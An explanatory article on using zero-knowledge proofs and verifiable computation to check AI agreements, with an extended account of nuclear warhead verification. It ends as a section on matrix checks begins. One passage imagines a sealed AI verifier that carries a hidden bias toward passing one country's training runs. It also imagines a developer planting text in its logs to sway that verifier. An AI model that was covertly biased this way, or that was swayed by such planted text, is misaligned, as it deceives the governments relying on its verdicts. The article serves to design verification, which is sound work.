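# Zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation for checking compliance with AI agreements

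## What must the verifier of an AI agreement check, and what is a zero-knowledge proof?

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the 1980s. Verifiable computation, a related field, offers ways to confirm that a computer ran a stated program correctly without repeating all the work. Both have found much of their practical use in cryptocurrencies. They are also relevant to how states or companies that agree to limit AI could check on one another.

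The prover is the party that makes a claim and must show it is true, usually an AI developer or the state responsible for that developer. The verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as an inspectorate or a rival government.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse any limit unless it can trust the others to keep theirs. Their study is a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed. It draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think governments might be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify.

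The obvious way to check compliance is to inspect the developer, but the developer has good reason to refuse. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and whoever copies the weights has the model. The training data and the code are nearly as valuable. An inspector from a rival state is the kind of person a developer's security staff work to keep out. Wasil and colleagues include inspections of developers among their ten methods, with interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews, but they concede that governments may find on-site inspection intrusive. How much intrusion a government will accept depends partly on how much it distrusts the other side, and that distrust is also what makes inspection necessary. Nuclear inspectors faced the same conflict when they had to confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning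 its design.

### What there is to check

Most of the rules an agreement could contain come down to four claims. The rules in this table are illustrations, and no treaty contains them.

| Claim | Example of a rule | What an open check would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | A company may offer the public only the model that inspectors tested in March | The weights, and the users' questions |
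| How much computing trained it | No training run may exceed 10^27 operations without a licence | Training code, logs and data |
| Which tests it passed | Before release, a model must score below an agreed level on a test of help with biological weapons | The weights, and perhaps the test questions |
| That nobody is training anything else | Every large data centre must account for all the hours its chips worked | All the other work in the building, commercial and military |

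For scale, Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 operations of training.

The first three claims concern declared computing, meaning computing that a party has reported to the verifier. The fourth differs because it also covers undeclared computing, so the verifier has to establish that something is absent. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. For declared computing, they want to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that test results are real. For undeclared computing, they want an account of everything that known data centres do and some assurance that no hidden ones exist.

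Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking that could back one another up, namely security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. None of the six is a cryptographic proof. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues judge that the layers that rely on hardware will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. A purely mathematical method would therefore be useful, at least for checking declared activity.

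### The agreements that exist

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to limit the training of AI models. The closest in legal form is a convention that the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training. The treaty was not in force in September, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and only the European Union had ratified it by then.

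In the United States, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising "robust internal controls" and work with outside auditors. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the company may satisfy the company's board and perhaps its own government, but this arrangement gives the Chinese government nothing it could check.

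In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI, and a line for notifying each other of incidents. In both the American and the Chinese official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides planned to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

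That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed there that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained this. It is hard to see how anyone could verify such an understanding, with cryptography or any other method, when nobody has written down what would count as breaking it.

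Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. It lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. Neither the United States nor China signed. The developers that signed promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further, with a multilateral framework that includes independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. VOA reported that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

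So a verifier has no treaty text to work from yet, and any discussion of methods has to guess at the rules.

### Proving without showing

A standard first example of a zero-knowledge proof needs no mathematics. A woman has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Her friend is colour-blind and cannot tell them apart. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. She is the prover and he is the verifier.

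He takes a ball in each hand and puts both hands behind his back. He shows her one ball and puts it back. Then he tosses a coin where she cannot see it. On heads he brings out the other ball, and on tails the same one. He asks her whether he switched. She looks at the colour and answers, and they repeat this as often as he likes.

If the balls really differ, she answers correctly every time. Cryptographers call this completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier.

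Now suppose she is lying and both balls are red. She sees the same thing whether or not he switched them, so she can only guess, and she guesses right half the time. His tosses are independent, so her chance of passing *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about 1 in a million after twenty. This property is called soundness, meaning that a false claim passes only with a stated, very small probability. Each extra round halves that probability, so the friend can make it as small as he likes. It never reaches zero, however, so the method gives less certainty than a proof in geometry. The method also depends on her not knowing the results of his coin tosses. If he switches in a regular pattern, or if she can see his hands in a mirror, she can lie and pass every round.

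The remaining property, zero-knowledge, means that the friend learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Nobody can list everything a person might infer from a conversation, so cryptographers establish this property with a simulator, a procedure that produces a imitation record of the conversation without the prover. The real record of a twenty-round session shows, for each round, whether the friend switched the balls and what the prover answered, and with an honest prover the two always match. The friend could invent such a record alone, without her or the balls, by tossing a coin twenty times, writing "switched" or "did not switch" for each toss, and filling in the matching answer. The invented record follows exactly the same probabilities as the real one, so no test could tell them apart. Anything he could work out from the real record he could also work out from the one he made without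 her help, so he cannot learn from the real record which ball is red.

More generally, a proof is zero-knowledge if, for every possible verifier, an efficient program called the simulator can produce records that look like that verifier's real exchanges with the prover, using only the statement being proved and without contacting the prover.

The real session convinces the verifier, even though he could have invented the record, because he knows that he tossed the coin first and that the prover answered without seeing it. A written record cannot show this, so he cannot pass his conviction on. A video of the session would persuade nobody else, since the two of them might have rehearsed it.

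The words "every possible verifier" matter especially when the verifier is a hostile government. Suppose the friend cheats by replacing one of the two balls with a third whose colour he wants to know. Her answer tells him whether it matches the ball he showed before. He could not have produced that answer on his own, so the simulator fails and a secret leaks. The two-ball game is safe only if the friend follows the rules, so it would not be enough between rival states, where the verifier may cheat.

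### From two balls to a model

To use the idea on an AI model, the developer must first specify which model it is talking about by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes secret data without revealing it. A common way to make one is to feed the weights and a long random number into a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string. The widely used SHA-256, for example, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of data. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights that gives the same string, so the developer cannot swap models afterwards without detection. The random number prevents the verifier from testing guesses at the weights by hashing them and comparing the results with the commitment.

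Call the published string *C*, the hash function *H*, an agreed test *T* and an agreed limit *Y*. The developer's claim about the test then becomes a precise statement:

*There are weights w and a random number r such that C = H(w, r), and the score of w on T is below Y.*

Everyone knows *C*, *H*, *T* and *Y*, but only the developer knows *w* and *r*. A zero-knowledge proof of this statement would convince a verifier that the model behind the commitment scored under the limit, without the developer sharing the weights. It would not show that the developer serves that model to its customers. A developer could commit to a small, harmless model and prove a true statement about that one. Linking the commitment to the model in use takes a further proof, which is why the table above lists the two claims separately.

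The two-ball game requires every verifier to be present and toss his own coins, which would not work for an agreement with dozens of parties. Cryptographers remove this requirement with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which computes the coin tosses from a hash of the prover's earlier messages. The prover cannot simply pick convenient tosses, and anyone can recompute them later, so the proof becomes a file that any party can check at any time.

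This convenience requires the parties to assume that the hash function behaves enough like a fair coin, and it lets a cheat make attempts in private until one succeeds. At odds of one in a million, a computer that makes a million attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Designers therefore aim for odds closer to one in 2^100, a number roughly equal to 1 followed by thirty zeros.

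### An AI verifier or a proof checker

Besides cryptography, the two states could resolve the conflict between checking and secrecy by using an AI system as the inspector. They would seal it inside a computer, let it read the weights, code and training logs, allow it to output only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then wipe the machine. An AI system in this role is called an AI verifier. A proof checker, by contrast, is the small program that accepts or rejects a cryptographic proof.

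An AI verifier could read untidy evidence as a human inspector does, and it could apply rules that nobody knows how to turn into a formula, such as a ban on research aimed at new weapons. But both sides would have to trust it. If an American company trained it, China would want to rule out a hidden tendency to pass American training runs, and there is no dependable way to search a large model for such a tendency. A developer under inspection might also plant text in its logs to sway the judgement. Neither side could detect these problems from the verdict alone, because a corrupted verifier can give the same verdict as a sound one.

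A proof checker is a short program based on public mathematics, so each state can write its own, run it on its own machines and compare results with the others. States do not need to trust the prover or whoever built its computers. If the cryptographic assumptions hold and the checker has no bugs, it will reject a false statement, except with the tiny probability that soundness allows.

The central question is how much of the AI verifier's job a proof checker could take over. A proof establishes only the exact statement that the parties wrote down, so if *T* is a poor test of danger, a valid proof about *T* is of little use. Someone also has to submit a proof, and the owner of a hidden data centre will not submit one.

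## How can inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design?

Arms-control specialists faced the conflict between verification and secrecy long before anyone proposed limits on AI. Gustavus Simmons, who managed the applied mathematics department at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was writing about it by the early 1980s. Verifying a ban on nuclear tests requires instruments inside the monitored country, such as seismometers that detect underground explosions. The monitoring state worries that the host will send it false signals and continue testing, while the host worries that the instruments will transmit more information than the treaty allows.

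Simmons worked on authenticating such data without hiding it. The instrument sends each reading unencrypted, so the host can see what leaves the country, and adds a digital signature, a number that depends on the reading and on a secret key. If the host alters the reading, the signature no longer matches. Simmons also found that some signature schemes let the signer choose certain random numbers, which can carry a hidden message. He called this a subliminal channel. Signatures protected the data, but both sides still had to worry about who built the instrument, and the cryptographer Don Coppersmith ended a summary of the problem by asking "Who supplies the hardware? Can that person cheat?"

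Nobody minded the other side seeing the seismic readings. With a warhead the readings are exactly what the host wants to hide.

### Comparing a warhead with a trusted one

Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. A treaty that covered warheads in storage, or that gave a state credit for destroying them, would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep the weapons.

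*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two existing approaches and proposes a new one. According to the paper, the more popular existing approach relied on attributes. The parties agree on a few properties that are not secret, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, and an instrument reports whether the object has them. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The weakness of this approach is that once the parties have fixed the thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

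The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. The inspector checks that the item's radiation fingerprint matches the template's. This makes cheating much harder, because a fake has to resemble a real warhead in detail, but the fingerprint also reveals the warhead's design.

The usual remedy was an information barrier, a sealed set of electronics that measures the warhead, does the comparison internally and lights a green or a red lamp. Its main problem is that both sides must trust the device. The inspector could use it to siphon off data, and the owner could make it pass a harmless object as a warhead, as Physics World noted. A sealed AI verifier would have the same problem, with a more complicated machine inside. Areg Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News that verification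 methods that reveal enough to be effective tend to reveal too much to be politically acceptable.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an inspection that never records the secret at all.

### Filling the detector in advance

They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses any nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

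Suppose each of the last two buckets already held 512 marbles and each bag held 37. Bob counts 549 marbles in each bucket, so he knows that the bags match. He never saw how many marbles the buckets held at the start, so he cannot work out that each bag held 37. If the bags differ, Alice needs a pair of buckets with unequal starting counts that offset the difference. She goes undetected only if Bob happens to leave that pair for last, which is one chance in ten.

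A bubble detector can replace the bucket. It is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of overheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn to vapour and swell into a visible bubble that stays in place. The number of bubbles measures how many neutrons the tube has received, and new bubbles add to any already there.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned this into an inspection procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) and published a version of it in *Nature* in 2014. The host, who owns the warheads, is the prover, and the inspector is the verifier. Simplified to one reference warhead and one item under test, the 2013 procedure runs as follows.

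1. The two sides agree on a number, *N*max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces the angle at which she wants the sealed containers to stand and the positions at which she wants detectors.
3. The host knows his own design, so he can calculate the count *N*exp that a real warhead would give at each position. In private, he exposes two detectors for each position until each holds about *N*max − *N*exp bubbles. He wraps them in something opaque, such as black tape, because this preload is as sensitive as the design.
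4. For every pair, the inspector decides which detector goes with the reference warhead and which goes with the item under test.
5. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons with an energy of 14.1 million electronvolts (MeV), and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose *N*max is 1,000. At one position the warhead is thick and lets through only enough neutrons for 300 bubbles, so the host preloads 700. At another position it lets through enough for 800, so the host preloads 200. The preloads act like a photographic negative that cancels the warhead's image, so every detector in the array finishes near 1,000.

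The inspector already knew that a genuine item would give a count of 1,000 everywhere, so she could have written down a list of such counts without leaving home. This is the simulator argument for zero-knowledge, applied to a physical measurement.

The scatter in the counts must not leak anything either. Neutrons strike at random, so bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the expected count is 1,000, the actual count typically lands within about 32 of it, roughly the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, all the scatter would come from the 300 bubbles of the real measurement, and its typical size would be about 17. An inspector who saw counts bunched that tightly at one position could infer the 300, and by doing this at every position she could rebuild the radiograph. So the preload needs random scatter of its own,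 which it gets if the host makes it with a neutron source. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its scatter depends only on the total, so the inspector cannot infer the split between 700 and 300.

### Why the inspector chooses

A host might remove valuable material from the item under test. If he preloads the detectors honestly, the reference warhead produces a flat result and the fake does not. He could improve his chances by preloading one detector in each pair to suit the fake, but this works only if that detector is used on the fake, and the inspector decides which detector goes with which item. If she uses it on the reference warhead, both counts come out wrong.

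*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), a set of slides for a talk at Los Alamos, describes a procedure in which the inspector chooses between whole arrays of detectors. It gives her confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five, though halving the chance of missing a fake each round would give nearly 97 per cent after five. In the 2013 procedure, she chooses separately for every pair of detectors. In principle this is a much stricter test, because a fake that differs clearly from the reference at ten positions would need ten lucky choices in a row to pass, about one chance in a thousand.

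With more items, the host has more ways to cheat. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out his best plan when there are *n* items, of which one is the reference. He should make all the other *n* − 1 items fakes and prepare matching preloads for them, with a single honest preload for the reference. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, so the honest one lands on the reference with probability 1/*n*. If it lands anywhere else, at least one item meets the wrong preload, and the host escapes with a probability of at most β, the chance that such a mismatch passes the statistical test. Altogether his chance of escape is at most

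1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) β.

For ten items and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.19. Philippe and colleagues think that may be enough to deter a host, and repeating the test lowers the figure below 0.04 if the tests are independent. The calculation depends on the physical assumption that each significant fake can be exposed by some combination of angle and neutron energy, which the inspector still has to find.

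A host that cheats also loses the guarantee of confidentiality. When an item and a preload do not match, the counts are no longer flat, and the resulting pattern contains information about the design.

To test how well the counts separate real from fake, Glaser and colleagues simulated the British Test Object in their 2013 paper. Laboratories use this dummy to calibrate imaging equipment. It has concentric shells of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel, including 7.75 kg of tungsten. In the simulated fake, lead rings of the same size replaced the tungsten ones. With 367 detectors and *N*max at 1,000, the fake was easy to detect. The simplest effective test averaged the squared differences between the counts and 1,000, an average that should be about 1,000 for a genuine item. With the alarm set so that 5 per cent of genuine items would fail, this test needed 60 to 65 detectors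 to keep the share of fakes that passed below 1 per cent, while other standard tests needed up to 150.

With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, about five in 100 genuine warheads would fail the first test. Glaser and colleagues would retest those, and they expect this to resolve the false alarms quickly.

Glaser and Goldston's slides also simulate a cheat smaller than the lead swap: the host has cut a 543-gram segment, 7 per cent of the tungsten, from the outer ring. They then repeat the lead swap with *N*max at 5,000. Random scatter is about 3 per cent of a count of 1,000 but only 1.4 per cent of a count of 5,000, so a higher count makes small losses easier to see, though it requires longer exposures or more detectors.

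The cryptographers Ben Fisch, Daniel Freund and Moni Naor soon formally defined physical zero-knowledge in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (2014), which also applies the idea to comparing DNA profiles. Unlike a digital message, which consists only of its bits, a physical object has many properties that someone might measure. Philippe and colleagues therefore have to assume that the inspector can only count the bubbles in the tubes. Neutrons leave materials slightly radioactive, for instance, and an inspector who could measure that radioactivity might learn something about the preload.

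### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of warheads, they used patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. A generator fired 14 MeV neutrons at the cubes for about four minutes per exposure. They repeated each case ten times and added up the bubbles, which gave an effective *N*max of 1,191.

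The test statistic sums the squared deviations at the seven positions, scaled to the expected noise, so a genuine item should score around 7. The *P* value is the probability that a genuine item would score at least as high as the tested item by chance.

| Item under the hood | Test statistic | *P* value |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453.35 | below 10^−16 |
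| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10^−16 |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10^−16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The test clearly detected three of the fakes. The last was borderline: an inspector would reject it with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent but accept it at 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. The experiment supports the principle but gives little evidence of how well a real inspection would work, because it used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

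It also found a possible leak that the ideal protocol does not have. The host calculates his preloads from radiographs of a genuine item, which contain random errors. If he reuses the same radiographs across inspections, the same errors recur and do not average out, and their typical size depends on how many neutrons the warhead lets through. He can make the errors as small as he likes by taking more radiographs beforehand.

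The Princeton group chose bubble detectors because they contain no electronics. With an electronic detector, the host might tamper with the settings after the inspector has made her choice, or the inspector might find a way to read out the preload. Both risks are much smaller with a tube of gel. Philippe and colleagues did use a computer for the counting. They photographed the tubes with a commercial reader and counted the bubbles with its software. But by then the bubbles are no longer secret, and anyone can check the software's count against a large print of the photograph, as they did.

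Coppersmith's question about who supplies the hardware still needs an answer. In Philippe and colleagues' scheme, the host makes the detector tubes and the inspector picks some to take home and test. After the measurement, she can also choose tubes to be reset and exposed again to show that they worked. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020), the inspector makes the tubes instead. Before she travels, she shines a laser into each one at randomly chosen points and angles and keeps a private list of the resulting light patterns. The droplets inside scatter light in a way that should be practically impossible to copy, so she can use the list to recognise her own tubes. The host can X-ray the tubes for anything forbidden, because they do not respond to X-rays, and can destroy a random sample in testing.

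### Plutonium of the wrong grade

The Princeton method has a weakness because it relies on fast neutrons. Weapons plutonium is usually more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, while plutonium from power reactors contains far more of the other isotopes and is easier to obtain. A host could keep the weapons plutonium and put reactor plutonium in the fake. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, point out that fast neutrons scatter almost identically from most of the heavy elements concerned, so the swap could go unnoticed.

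To tell isotopes apart, the Princeton group added a beam of much slower neutrons, at about 0.3 MeV, which cause fission at noticeably different rates in different isotopes. Glaser and Goldston simulated lowering the plutonium-239 content of an 8 cm plutonium ball from 93.7 to 81.2 per cent. *N*max was 10,000 bubbles, of which only about 1,540 came from the ball.

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT, 2016) instead compares isotopes using nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs a photon and emits it again, at energies specific to each isotope. The beam passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil that the host has made in secret from the same kinds of isotope. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer photons at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the more faintly the foil glows at those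 energies. The inspector measures the glow, but she does not know how much of the isotope is in the foil, so she cannot work out how much is in the warhead. If the foil stays in place, she can still tell whether the reference warhead and the item under test produce the same glow.

In simulations with a model of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements were enough to detect a standard set of fakes. Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method at MIT on stand-ins for a genuine and a fake warhead (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). The intensities near 2.2 MeV distinguished the two with high confidence in what the team considers a realistic measuring time. However, the inspector sees a spectrum rather than a flat count, and Hecla and Danagoulian, one of whom helped invent the method, concede that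 it is not fully zero-knowledge and needs careful checks for leaks.

Hecla and Danagoulian tried to authenticate warheads without revealing their design by using slow neutrons, with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts. Each isotope of uranium or plutonium strongly absorbs neutrons at a few particular energies in this range, which leaves notches in the beam's spectrum. The test covers only the pit, the hollow plutonium shell at the centre of the weapon, and a second piece of plutonium, called a reciprocal mask, hides the pit's shape.

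If the plutonium shell has outer radius *r*₀ and inner radius *r*₁, a neutron that crosses it at height *y* from the centre, where *y* is less than *r*₁, passes through 2(√(*r*₀² − *y*²) − √(*r*₁² − *y*²)) of plutonium. The host makes the mask's thickness at that height equal to *D* minus this amount, so every neutron crosses a total thickness *D* and the pair absorbs like a flat plate. In simulations, the image of the pit with its mask was statistically the same as that of a plain slab.

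The spectrum would still show the grade of the plutonium, so the host adds another slab whose thickness and isotopic mix the inspector doesn't know. In a simulation, she could then narrow the pit's plutonium-239 content only to between 70 and 93 per cent. She also learns an upper limit on the mass, but the host can set it too high to be useful. For example, she learns nothing new from a limit of 10 kg, because a weapon is widely known to need around 6 kg. Yet a pit of reactor-grade plutonium, with 40.8 per cent plutonium-239, could be distinguished from a genuine one after only 100,000 neutrons, which a research reactor's beam could deliver in a fraction of a second.

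All of that was simulated. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) tested a simplified version at a particle accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The researchers had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten as stand-ins for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The genuine object was a cylinder 30 mm long, with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten. They replaced the mask with a filter of flat metal plates whose make-up the inspector would not know. They replaced the array with a single detector about 15 metres from the source, which measured each neutron's energy from its travel time.

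Cylinders with equal parts of the two metals, or with the proportions reversed, failed in runs of about five minutes. These fakes were cruder than the swap of plutonium grades, but Engel and Danagoulian's simulations, which draw on the measured data, indicate that the method would catch that swap too. They also made a box with the same thickness of each metal along the beam as the genuine cylinder. As they expected, it passed head-on (*P* = 0.42), but it failed when turned by 45 and by 90 degrees. Accurate copies passed at all three angles (*P* = 0.94, 0.98 and 0.58), even though the accelerator had to restart during one comparison.

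The host needs a fresh filter for each angle, or the inspector could subtract one measurement from another and cancel the filter out. Rotation alone would also miss some fakes, because hollow spheres with the same wall thickness but different radii look alike at every angle when turned about their centres. The inspector must therefore also shift the object sideways by a random amount.

| Method | What the inspector records | What remains hidden | Fakes it exposes | Evidence |
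|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast neutrons, preloaded bubble detectors | A flat count | Shape and composition, if the items match and the set-up is exact | Changes of shape or material, but some isotope swaps may pass | Experiment with steel and aluminium |
| Photons and a secret foil | The glow of the foil | Much of the design, short of full zero-knowledge | Changes of isotope or shape | Simulation, and an experiment with stand-ins |
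| Slow neutrons and a reciprocal mask | The image and spectrum of a flat plate | Shape, and the exact grade of the plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium, changes of thickness | Simulation only |
| Slow neutrons, a secret filter and one detector | The combined spectrum of item and filter | Exact mass and isotopes, though upper limits leak | Wrong mixtures, and wrong shapes after rotation | Experiment with molybdenum and tungsten |

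Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their system is zero-knowledge, and it relies on electronics, so they too must address who supplies the electronics. They propose that the inspectors bring *n* identical sets of instruments and that the host take apart all but two. If exactly two of the sets contain a hidden device, the chance that the host leaves those two is 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or one in 45 for ten sets. A newer proposal, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), combines a neural network with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout.

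### Where the first genuine warhead comes from

Each of these methods shows that two objects are the same, but not that either is a warhead. A panel at Sandia made this its main criticism of the Princeton protocol in 2015. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues wrote in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that every item a host ever declares could match every other, and all of them could be the equivalent of an empty container. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a reference that the inspector trusts for some reason other than a match.

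The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a base and pick the reference warhead at random from a missile on duty. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that it will be real because a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. That seems a reasonable inference about most states most of the time, but it rests on their motives rather than on physical evidence. Comparing warheads from several missiles with one another would strengthen it.

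From then on, the two sides must guard the reference jointly under tamper-proof seals, and the Princeton scheme requires it at every later inspection. Methods that examine only the pit add a stage in which the host dismantles the weapons out of the inspectors' sight and puts the pits in marked boxes. The inspectors then check the unmarked boxes with a Geiger counter to make sure that nothing radioactive has gone into them. Keeping a reference would be easier for an AI developer, because a published commitment fixes a model's weights without anyone having to guard a file.

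Marleau and colleagues had other objections, most of them about errors. In cryptography, a failed round reveals nothing and is quick and easy to repeat, so the parties can run a thousand of them. A warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that many more than tens of measurements per object were conceivable. A failed measurement can also reveal information about the design. If the container is slightly out of line with the preload, the edges of the warhead's parts appear in the counts. If the neutron source fails to fire, the inspector gets the whole preload, which reveals the design. Misalignments too slight to notice in any one test could build up a picture of the warhead over many inspections. Because failures can reveal information, the inspector cannot easily ask to see the system reject a fake, the test she would most want before relying on it.

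Some of this leakage can be prevented. The simple statistical tests don't depend on where each count came from, so the host can shuffle the detectors before the inspector reads them. She would then learn that something differs but not where. Glaser and Goldston also proposed a physical form of commitment. The two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film, and the host examines the detectors in private to make sure they contain nothing secret. Only then does the inspector read them and check them against the photographs to see whether the host has altered anything.

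The panel also noted that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, but other governments will want to know that the host and the inspector did not stage the inspection. The Fiat–Shamir method solves this problem for digital proofs. Warhead inspections have no equivalent, so outsiders would have to watch or take the inspector's word.

The method has not been used under a treaty. Engel and Danagoulian wrote in 2019 that no treaty requiring verified dismantlement of warheads existed, although American and European laboratories had practised the chain of custody in exercises. Even if an agreement adopted the method, inspectors could use it only on the warheads that a state presented. Glaser and Goldston's slides list covert warheads outside the inspection regime as "(very) important, but not discussed here".

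## How can a small computer check the work of a much larger one?

A warhead inspector compares two objects in the same room, but a claim about an AI model concerns a computation that may have run on thousands of chips for weeks. The verifier will usually have neither comparable machines nor the weights, and a proof would be of little use if checking it meant repeating the computation. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, and matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in AI, is a good example.

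### Multiplying by a random vector

Running or training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B* the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, because the product has *n*² entries and each takes *n* multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product *C* with about 3*n*² multiplications.

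*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives a version of the test that uses a single random number *r*. The verifier forms the vector *x* = (1, *r*, *r*², …), multiplies *B* by *x*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *x*. The test takes little computation because each of its three multiplications involves only a table and a single column.

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and we work modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The true product has rows (8, 0) and (10, 6), but the prover claims (8, 0) and (10, 7). The verifier picks *r* = 3, which makes *x* = (1, 3).

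1. *B* times *x* is (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31), or (1, 9) modulo 11.
2. *A* times (1, 9) is (1 + 18, 3 + 36) = (19, 39), or (8, 6).
3. The claimed *C* times *x* is (8 + 0, 10 + 21) = (8, 31), or (8, 9).

The results differ, so the verifier rejects the claim. The false row is off by (0, 1), which changes the result by *r*, so the false claim would have passed only if the verifier had picked *r* = 0. More generally, a row that is off by (*d*₀, *d*₁) changes the result by *d*₀ + *d*₁*r*, and because 11 is prime, at most one of the 11 possible values of *r* makes this zero. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/11.

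For larger tables, the change is a polynomial in *r* of degree at most *n* − 1, which has at most *n* − 1 zeros. The chance that the test misses the change is therefore at most (*n* − 1)/*q*, where *q* is the prime. With 4,096 rows and a prime near 2^61, this is about one in 560 trillion. Multiplying the tables takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer. This ratio grows with *n*.

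The test works only if the prover fixes *C* before learning *r*. A prover that knew *r* would be 3 could claim (7, 7) as the second row and pass, because 7 + 21 = 28 is also 6 modulo 11. Nobody has found a general way to check a product without random choices that is faster than recomputing it. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) describe finding one as a longstanding challenge.

### How many entries to check

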